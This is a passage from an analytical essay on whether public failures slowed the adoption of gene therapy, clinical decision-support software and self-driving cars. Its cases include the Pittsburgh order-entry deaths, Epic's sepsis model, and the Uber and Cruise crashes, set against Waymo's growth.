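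These events are better evidence of the response to Elevidys and Capsida than of the response to the two Chinese deaths, which became public only in July and August 2026. They also show what regulators and successful companies did, but not how many projects others quietly dropped.

Gene therapy in 2025 was in roughly the same position as antibodies in 2006. Doctors had treatments that worked, and families could see children who were alive because of them. There were also more than twice as many new trials as in 1999, so a problem with one vector affected a smaller part of the field. Regulators and companies could stop using a particular dose or viral shell, or halt a single trial, and let the rest continue.

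Investment is a poor measure of the effect of these deaths, because gene therapy also has serious commercial problems. Even a safe treatment for a rare disease can fail if too few people can pay for it. Hanna and colleagues report that the maker of the first gene therapy approved in Europe wanted about €1.1 million per patient, but the French health authority did not recommend the treatment and a German committee could not quantify its added benefit. Those objections were about value for money. AJMC (2024) lists similar obstacles from the latest review of trials, including the difficulty of making enough high-quality vector, the price of treatment and unequal access.

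Changes at the FDA also affect share prices. BioPharma Dive reported that shares in gene therapy companies rallied on news that Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of regulating their products, was leaving. Investors seem to have been worried about how much evidence the agency would demand, because his departure would have given them little reason to buy if they had feared only more deaths.

It is too soon to say that the field has escaped a setback from the deaths of 2025. After Gelsinger died, researchers kept starting trials at the expected rate for two years before the number fell. On the same schedule, a decline would first appear in the trial counts for 2028.

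## Clinical decision support and its failures, from the 1970s to the present

*Clinical decision support* is software that gives clinicians advice, warnings or predictions about a particular patient. It has existed since the early 1970s, but for decades very few doctors used it. No single death changed its history as Jesse Gelsinger's changed gene therapy. The most serious harm that researchers have linked to it is a rise in deaths among children at a Pittsburgh hospital. The rise became public in 2005, when the technology was more than 30 years old and still rare, so those deaths can't explain most of the delay in its adoption.

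### Accurate programs that few doctors used

In Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues built a program for patients with sudden abdominal pain. A doctor recorded each patient's symptoms in a standard way. The program compared them with the records of earlier patients and used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely appendicitis and other common causes were. In a trial of 552 patients that ended in 1972, the computer-aided diagnosis was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient.

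The doctors also improved during the trial. The share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and surgeons opened far fewer abdomens only to find nothing wrong. Both rates rose back towards their old levels after the trial ended. The doctors may have gained less from the computer's answers than from asking every patient the same questions and learning how often they themselves were wrong.

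*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial of the approach in eight centres with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The accuracy of the doctors' first diagnoses rose from 45.6% before the computers were introduced to 65.3% afterwards. Sutton tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989). It was right in 48% to 59% of cases and an amended version in 56% to 62%, compared with 65% for the doctors. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

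The two studies can both be correct. Adams and colleagues measured how well doctors did with a computer's help, whereas Sutton compared the program with doctors. A program that is worse than a doctor can still make the doctor more careful. But together the two papers gave hospitals no clear reason to buy such a program, even though nobody had claimed that the program had hurt a patient.

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s. It used several hundred rules written by experts to identify the bacteria causing an infection and recommend antibiotics. *Analysis of Publication Activity and Research Trends in the Field of AI* puts its success rate at 69%. In its best-known test, published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing which treatments a computer had chosen. They rated 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared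 with between 42.5% and 62.5% for the five Stanford specialists in the test.

Despite these results, MYCIN never entered routine use. According to *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality in Empirical Antimicrobial*, the obstacles were the time it took to enter data, the lack of personal computers, and ethical concerns. Hospitals kept their records on paper, so doctors had to type in facts that were already on file. In *Perspective*, a microbiologist's account of 60 years of computing in the field, Amsterdam (2023) blames the limited number of rules that could fit into clinical work. It was also unclear who would be liable if a doctor followed bad advice from a machine, although no accident had caused this fear.

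### Ordering systems in Los Angeles and Pittsburgh

Decision support reached more hospitals as part of *order entry* systems, in which doctors type orders for drugs and tests instead of writing them on paper. The software can warn of a wrong dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. Interest grew after 1999, when the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded that avoidable errors in hospitals kill up to 98,000 patients a year. A 2000 California law also required hospitals to plan how they would reduce medication errors, according to DocNotes' *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center suspends CPOE* (2003).

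Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles built its own system instead of buying a proven one, and introduced it in October 2002. Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003) reported doctors' complaints that it endangered patients and required too much work. The doctors had heard that it cost $34 million, but hospital officials said that figure was too high. By January 2003 several hundred doctors were demanding an end to the experiment, according to NBC News' *Cedars-Sinai doctors cling to pen and paper*, and the hospital suspended the system that month.

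Cardiologist Mark Urman said the system caused "too many safety issues", but the case became famous without being linked to a well-known death. eWeek's *CPOE Failure Offers Lessons* (2004) reported that the hospital's own review found problems with clinical and administrative workflows. Workflow and safety are hard to separate here, because a slow screen can endanger a patient who has stopped breathing.

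An official said Cedars-Sinai would not restart its computer physician order entry system before 2006, so the hospital lost at least three years (California Healthline, *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006, Official*). Other hospitals heard about the shutdown. The Hospitalist's *Blessing or Curse?* describes it as a widely cited example of how resistance from doctors can derail such projects. In the Washington Post report that NBC News republished, David Brailer, the federal official in charge of promoting electronic records, said that up to 30% of them fail.

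But cost was a simpler reason for hospitals to wait. California Healthline's *Few Hospitals Installing Computerized Order Entry Systems* cites a 2003 estimate that an average-sized hospital would pay $7.9 million to install order entry and $1.34 million a year to keep it running. A group of large employers had set a standard that three quarters of a hospital's doctors should order electronically, and fewer than 1% of private hospitals fully met it.

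*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) revealed the deaths in Pittsburgh. The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh had introduced the system throughout the hospital in six days, hoping to save lives. The study covered 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals for specialised care, over the 13 months before the change and the five months after it.

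| Period | Children | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before order entry | 1,394 | 39 | 2.80% |
| After order entry | 548 | 36 | 6.57% |

After adjusting for other differences between the children, Han and colleagues found that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with the new system (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). At the old death rate, about 15 of the 548 children would have died, about 21 fewer than actually did.

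One proposed explanation was that giving drugs took longer with the new system, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). Staff had previously been able to order drugs while a critically ill child was still on the way, but now they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered.

The study can't prove that the software killed anyone, because it compared deaths before and after the software was introduced, with no other hospital as a control. It covered thirteen months before and only five after, so seasonal changes in children's infections could have skewed the comparison. It also covered only transferred children, who were among the sickest patients and depended most on fast treatment. Still, the increase is too large to put down to chance. Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, told Relias Media's *Study* that, if it were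 up to him, he would call the technology "not ready for prime time".

A children's hospital in Seattle had a better result with the same commercial product. Its staff had worked with the Pittsburgh team and learned from the problems there, and Del Beccaro and colleagues reported in 2006 that deaths in its intensive care unit did not change in the 13 months after installation. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, a summary on the US government's patient safety site, the hospital prepared standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to get drugs without the computer in an emergency, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face.

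In 2010, Longhurst and colleagues reported that the death rate at Stanford's children's hospital fell by 20% after it introduced order entry. This too was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so it calls for the same caution as Pittsburgh's bad result. Other improvements in care may explain some of the drop.

Experience at the three hospitals suggests that the danger came mainly from how a hospital introduced the system, not from order entry itself. This helps explain why the Pittsburgh deaths did not discredit the technology. Another hospital could copy Seattle's precautions within months, whereas gene therapy researchers had to spend years looking for a safer vector.

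Order entry also disappointed less dramatically. Another hospital study, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, found that it reduced serious medication errors that reached children, but not the number of children injured by drugs. Dosing errors, the most common kind in children, did not decline, although the software had features designed to prevent them.

### What government money changed

In the mid-2000s, only about 6% of American hospitals had computerised ordering, according to NBC News. Adoption then rose quickly because of federal incentives, not because hospitals had forgotten Pittsburgh. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors billions of dollars to adopt electronic records, with payments starting in 2011. To qualify, hospitals had to use order entry and at least one decision support rule. Those that did not comply later lost some of their Medicare income.

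About 9% of general hospitals had at least a basic electronic record in 2008, and about 84% did in 2015. In *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2017), Adler-Milstein and Jha estimated how much of this increase was due to the Act. They used difference-in-differences to compare hospitals eligible for the Act's payments with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals.

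| Hospitals | Average yearly rise in adoption, 2008–10 | Average yearly rise, 2011–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 3.2 percentage points | 14.2 percentage points |
| Not eligible | 0.1 percentage points | 3.3 percentage points |

Growth accelerated by 11 points a year in the eligible hospitals and about 3 in the others, so the estimated effect of the Act is about 8 points a year. The comparison is imperfect because psychiatric hospitals have different needs and were hardly adopting electronic records even before 2011. Record systems were also becoming better and more familiar. But only a very large bias could account for an effect of this size.

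These figures also suggest that the early failures could have done only limited lasting damage. If we assume, pessimistically, that the news from Los Angeles and Pittsburgh stopped all growth in adoption among eligible hospitals for two years, then at 3.2 points a year, adoption would have been 6.4 points lower when the payments began. Adoption then grew by 14.2 points a year, so hospitals would have reached any given level only about five months late. Anyone who was ill before 2011 would still have faced the full two-year delay. The five-month estimate assumes that Congress would have passed the same law either way.

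Hospitals themselves mostly gave cost as their reason for waiting. In *Use of Electronic Health Records in U.S. Hospitals*, a 2009 survey by Jha, DesRoches and colleagues, 74% of hospitals without electronic records named the cost of buying them as a major barrier, and 44% named the cost of maintaining them. Resistance from doctors came third, at 36%. Some of that resistance may have come from fear for patients, as it did at Cedars-Sinai, but most of it could equally have come from dislike of extra typing.

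The subsidies made software cheaper and also brought test results, prescriptions and vital signs into computers, where a program could use them to give advice without anyone typing them in again. That removed one of the obstacles that had kept MYCIN out of hospitals and helped make a new generation of products possible.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients. Watson had become famous in 2011, when it won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM then invested heavily in medicine. It bought Merge Healthcare, a medical imaging firm, to obtain images for training Watson, according to *Analysis of Publication Activity and Research Trends in the Field of AI*.

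In 2018 the medical news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents in which doctors described some of Watson's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. Its trainers had relied largely on invented patients. For one of them, a man who was already bleeding severely, Watson recommended a drug that can cause serious bleeding. No known death resulted from Watson's advice. Customers had more ordinary complaints, for example that Watson told experienced cancer doctors little they didn't already know.

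The buyers who left were mainly leaving IBM. MD Anderson, a large cancer centre in Houston, had already put a separate Watson project on hold after spending about $62 million. IBM later stopped selling Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it sold much of its health data business. Watson for Oncology was one of the most heavily advertised products in medical AI, so its failure was a fair test of whether distrust would spread.

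Distrust did not visibly slow other developers. The FDA authorised 65 AI devices in 2018, 80 in 2019 and 114 in 2020 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). Most of those devices analyse medical images, though, so they may have been too different from Watson to share its reputation. Programs that recommend cancer treatments could have suffered a setback that these totals don't show.

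### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from data already in the record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had published a thorough outside test.

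Researchers at the University of Michigan, led by Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, published one in 2021. They checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. At the usual threshold for an alert, it would have:

- raised the alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18% of them;
- caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709, or 67%;
- been right in 843 of 6,971 alerts, or 12%.

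Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics. A hospital would therefore have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one patient the model could have helped in this way.

A standard measure of such models is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the difference to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when doctors began to act on it, so the model had learned partly to predict what doctors already suspected. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from other outside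 tests ranged from 47% to 83%.

The study did not identify anyone the model had harmed. A missed case harms a patient only if the software made staff less watchful and they would otherwise have noticed the case. Unnecessary alerts can harm other patients by drawing attention away from them, but nobody can identify a particular patient harmed this way.

Most hospitals had little reason to drop Epic's sepsis model abruptly, and many kept using it. Epic released a second version in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The University of Michigan's hospital used the original for its alerts until it switched in November 2024, more than three years after the university's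 researchers had shown that the model performed badly.

The new version is better. Wong and colleagues tested both on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, setting each to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Measure | Original model | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a sepsis patient above another patient | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

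Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts from the second version to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Each of the four systems had adjusted the model to its own patients, so a hospital that skips this step may get worse results. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the model saves lives.

Epic's sepsis model was repaired rather than abandoned after it failed, somewhat as CT scanners were after the radiation overdoses. The difference is that Epic's customers kept using the model while they waited, because it was already in their record system and replacing it would have been more work than tolerating it.

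### Clinical AI in 2026

Most American doctors now use AI at work, though more often for paperwork than for diagnosis. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, found that 72% of doctors used at least one AI application, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives 81%, but that figure includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

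| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Some of the growth may come from changes to the questionnaire, which listed 17 uses in 2026 and 15 in 2024. Doctors who like AI may also have been more willing to answer. But the rise is too big for either to be the main explanation, and it came after Watson and the sepsis model had both failed publicly.

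The number of products has also grown. By September 2026 the FDA's list contained 1,614 AI devices, Mesko reports. The agency authorised 130 in 2021, the year of the Michigan study, then 163 in 2022, 225 in 2023, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the total. None of the devices on the list uses generative AI, the technology behind the chatbots that doctors use to summarise research, so those chatbots are spreading outside the list.

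The list shows which devices may be sold, not how widely they are used or whether they benefit patients. About 96% of the devices took a route that requires the maker to show similarity to a product already on the market, but usually doesn't require a new clinical trial. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials, and found evidence on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission for just three.

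The strongest trial evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned each woman's mammogram either to radiologists with AI support or to the usual two readers without it. In the full results, reported in January 2026, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

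That last number may matter as much for adoption as the first two. De Dombal's program also did well in trials, but it gave doctors another form to fill in. A tool that finds more cancers and halves the reading workload gives a hospital both a medical and a financial reason to buy it.

Regulation has meanwhile loosened. A 2016 law exempts decision support software from medical device rules if, among other conditions, doctors can check the reasons for its advice themselves. In 2022 the FDA interpreted this exemption narrowly, treating software as a device if it gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that this held back innovation (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

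In January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the agency still regards software that gives a single recommendation as a device, but will choose not to regulate it if only one option makes medical sense. It will also choose not to regulate some risk scores, including its example of software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would need review if it predicted heart problems in the next 24 hours, because a doctor would have little time to question the answer. A sepsis alarm is just as urgent, so it would probably need review too.

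Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers for device companies, welcome much of the change but ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. The 2022 rules appeared a year after the Michigan study, which had called for more oversight. If the study led to the rules, they were the widest effect of the sepsis model's failure, and they lasted a little over three years. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the second version of the model during that time.

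The FDA has not decided how to treat generative AI. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to assess the technology's risks before sale and monitor it afterwards (FDA, 2026). Cautious rules could slow these products even though they have had no disaster comparable to the one in Pittsburgh.

### Fear of harm, or too much work

The evidence that failures delayed decision support as a whole is weak. Adoption was already very low before Cedars-Sinai and Pittsburgh, and it rose after them. The failures may still have caused some delay, but money changed the growth rate far more than any plausible reaction to those two hospitals could have. By the time most hospitals had electronic records, the delay was probably a few months, except at Cedars-Sinai.

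Failures seem to hurt individual vendors more than the whole technology, but even that pattern fits only one of the main cases well. IBM lost its product and much of its business. Cedars-Sinai had no outside vendor, and Seattle and Stanford went ahead with order entry after the Pittsburgh case. Epic kept hundreds of customers for a model that missed two thirds of cases. A vendor seems to suffer most when its product is separate and optional, as Watson was, and least when the product comes with software that the hospital already depends on.

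The best explanation for slow adoption is that decision support cost too much, needed data that hospitals did not have in electronic form, and added to doctors' work. Fear of harm also played some part. In the AMA's survey, 88% of doctors said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and effectiveness. When they ranked seven possible regulations, 31% put clear liability rules first, more than any other option.

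Those worries may help explain why more than twice as many doctors use AI to summarise research as to help with diagnosis, since a wrong diagnosis is more dangerous than a clumsy summary. But the same gap would appear if doctors simply preferred tools that save time, so the survey can't separate the two motives. The sepsis model is a better test of whether fear of harm limits adoption. It dealt with a deadly condition and was often wrong, so fear of harm should have stopped it sooner than MYCIN. Yet hospitals used it widely because it needed no typing.

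Quiet disappointment probably did more damage to clinical decision support than any single disaster, but mostly after the systems were installed. When nearly nine in ten alerts are wrong, staff learn to ignore them all, even the correct ones. This *alert fatigue* is common. Van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Some of those dismissals were correct, because many of the alerts were trivial.

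Disappointment is also much harder to study than an accident because it has no date, so researchers can't compare before and after. Sutton's poor results for the abdominal pain program may have discouraged hospitals for years, but they appeared when few hospitals were interested anyway. A hospital whose doctors dismiss nine warnings in ten still counts as having adopted decision support, so adoption figures can rise while much of the software does nothing for patients.

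## Self-driving cars after the Uber and Cruise crashes

Self-driving cars allow a cleaner test than clinical software does, because the field's two most damaging crashes have exact dates and a rival company was running similar cars in the same states. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Uber and GM later left the business. Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, kept operating in Arizona and California and now provides more than half a million rides a week.

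### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's modified Volvo was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, far from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which left plenty of time to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed what happened next in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

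| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
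| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause for such moments because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the employee to act during the pause, but the car gave her no warning that it had begun. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. By then it could not, so the software sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

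Immediate full braking would probably have made the crash much less severe. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. A rough calculation from its recorded speeds puts the car about 73 feet from the pedestrian when the software detected the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at perhaps 15 mph.

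Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking system. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that, in hindsight, this system was better at detecting a pedestrian in those conditions.

The employee was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings, even though 18 operators had been caught breaking the phone rules in less than a year.

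Uber knew about much of the danger. It trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. The software was immature, but the company had also removed protections that could have made up for the software's faults. Other developers did not necessarily share these failings.

### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after its crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test a week later. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber kept its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and those limits were still in place when the NTSB reported in November 2019. Uber sold the unit to Aurora, a self-driving company, in December 2020. By then the pandemic had also cut into Uber's main business.

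Toyota and the start-up nuTonomy also briefly paused their public tests. Waymo continued testing, and nine days after the Uber crash it announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars for its driverless service. By January 2019, 62 developers had permits to test in California with a human operator on board, up from about 50 shortly before the crash.

State rules changed less than we might expect after the Tempe crash. Pennsylvania published testing guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced it. Under the guidance, companies that wanted to test above 25 mph had to put a second person in the car or give a single operator extra training. The state's testing permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied for one, and none received one without supplying more information. California's rules for cars with no human on board took effect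 in April 2018, but the state had written them before the crash. Arizona did not change its rules, and the NTSB complained that other companies could still test there exactly as Uber had.

Investors did not abandon the field either. Honda and SoftBank committed a combined $5 billion to Cruise in 2018, according to Insurance Journal (2019), and Volkswagen was discussing an investment in Ford's self-driving company, Argo AI. Cruise was one of Uber's closest competitors, so the crash does not seem to have caused a general withdrawal of investment, though investment might have risen even more without it.

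### Fear and ridership

AAA, an American motoring organisation, has repeatedly asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

| Survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| Early 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2024 | 66% |
| Early 2025 | about 60% |

*Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) describes the ten-point rise in fear between December 2017 and April 2018 as a reversal that followed the Uber crash in Tempe and other incidents, including the death of a Tesla driver in California five days after the Uber crash, while the car's Autopilot system was steering. The rise is too large to attribute to chance in surveys of about 1,000 people. But fear was still below the 78% reported a year before the Uber crash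 in *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017), so without AAA's December survey, it would appear to have fallen.

Fear of self-driving cars did not rise measurably after the Cruise crash. It had risen sharply in early 2023, months before the crash, and CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) reports only that it had not decreased since then. Another 25% of drivers were unsure in 2024, so the percentage who are afraid can change without anyone becoming more willing to ride.

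National fear also seems to have had little effect on ridership, because companies could not yet serve everyone who wanted a ride. Only 13% of drivers said in 2025 that they would trust a self-driving car, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. But a robotaxi company in a few cities doesn't need the trust of most Americans. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the company carried nearly 150,000 people from its Dallas waiting list between February and August 2026, before it opened the service there to everyone. In a survey of 8,567 American adults in early 2026, Batur and Pendyala found that about one in fourteen had ridden in a self-driving car.

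### The dragging in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi could not avoid hitting her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph according to The Drive. She survived with serious injuries.

The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to leave the traffic lane. It should have stayed where it was after a frontal collision. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

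Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Company representatives met officials that day and played, or tried to play, a video that showed it, but did not mention the dragging aloud. A poor internet connection probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. Cruise was preoccupied with saying that a human driver had caused the accident.

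California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV based its order partly on the meeting of 3 October and wrote that Cruise's omission made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise then stopped its cars across the country. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off almost a quarter of Cruise's nearly 4,000 employees, Fortune (2024) reports.

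Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive officials in the meetings. But the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had admitted giving the federal road safety agency a false record about the crash and had agreed to pay $500,000. The two findings concern different communications, so both can be true, but the admission makes it harder to blame everything on a bad internet connection.

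### Crash, concealment and cost

The crash alone would probably have delayed Cruise by a few months. InsideEVs reports that after an earlier collision between a Cruise robotaxi and a fire truck, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet but did not suspend its permits. Dragging an injured person was worse, and it exposed a clear software fault. But Cruise updated the software and filed a recall the next month, so the DMV might have restored its permits fairly soon if it had been fully informed.

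Concealment gave the DMV a reason to distrust everything else Cruise told it, and led to the departure of Cruise's chief executive and many other leaders. According to Times of San Diego, the DMV suspended Cruise both because it found the cars unsafe and because it found that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the result of a "self-inflicted wound", which goes too far if it means the crash alone would have had no consequences.

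GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024, 14 months after the crash. Cruise was resuming operations by then, so no regulator forced GM out. In its announcement, GM (2024) cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand, and said it expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts Cruise's operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion, on less than $500 million in revenue. GM was also scaling back its plans for electric vehicles, according to CarSifu's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024).

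Still, the competition that GM mentioned had grown partly because Cruise was absent. By the end of 2024, Waymo was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week, while Cruise provided none. Without the concealment, GM would probably have kept the business for at least another year or two, though it might have given up later anyway. Argo AI had no comparable accident, but Ford and Volkswagen closed it in October 2022 after investing billions. Ford had concluded that profitable self-driving cars were still a long way off.

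### Waymo in the same two states

KQED reported that the suspension applied only to Cruise, although Waymo was operating in the same city. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco's city attorney repeated his call for another state agency to reverse its decision to allow unlimited expansion of driverless services. Instead, in March 2024, that agency allowed Waymo to expand to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco.

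Waymo's rides rose almost sixfold in the year after the Cruise crash. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the company's announcements.

| Year | Rides in the year | Areas open by year's end | Total miles with no human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.7 million | 2 | 7 million by October |
| 2024 | 4 million | 3 | 50 million by December |
| 2025 | 15 million | 5 | 127 million by September |
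| 2026 | 26 million at November's weekly rate | 15 by November | 270 million by June |

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the weekly rate and mileage for 2026, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gives the number of cities. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports 13 operating areas, perhaps because some areas contain more than one city.

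Waymo reports that over those 270 million miles its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death than comparable human drivers would have had. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that these totals give an incomplete picture because the cars and software keep changing. A mile driven by the 2023 software is weak evidence about the current version. Reimer also objects to the word "autonomous", since remote staff help the cars when they have trouble.

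The totals also reveal little about deaths on their own. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. Americans then suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the answer is

−ln(0.05)/(1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

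Waymo had nearly reached this distance by mid-2026, but its cars had been involved in a few fatal crashes. In at least two of them, another vehicle had run into a Waymo or the traffic around it. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are far more common.

Some of the serious crashes in Waymo's record are weak evidence of how well its cars drive. In June 2026, an SUV rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, seriously injuring the SUV's driver, according to a federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The next month, another SUV driver was seriously hurt after hitting a Waymo that was slowing down in Las Vegas.

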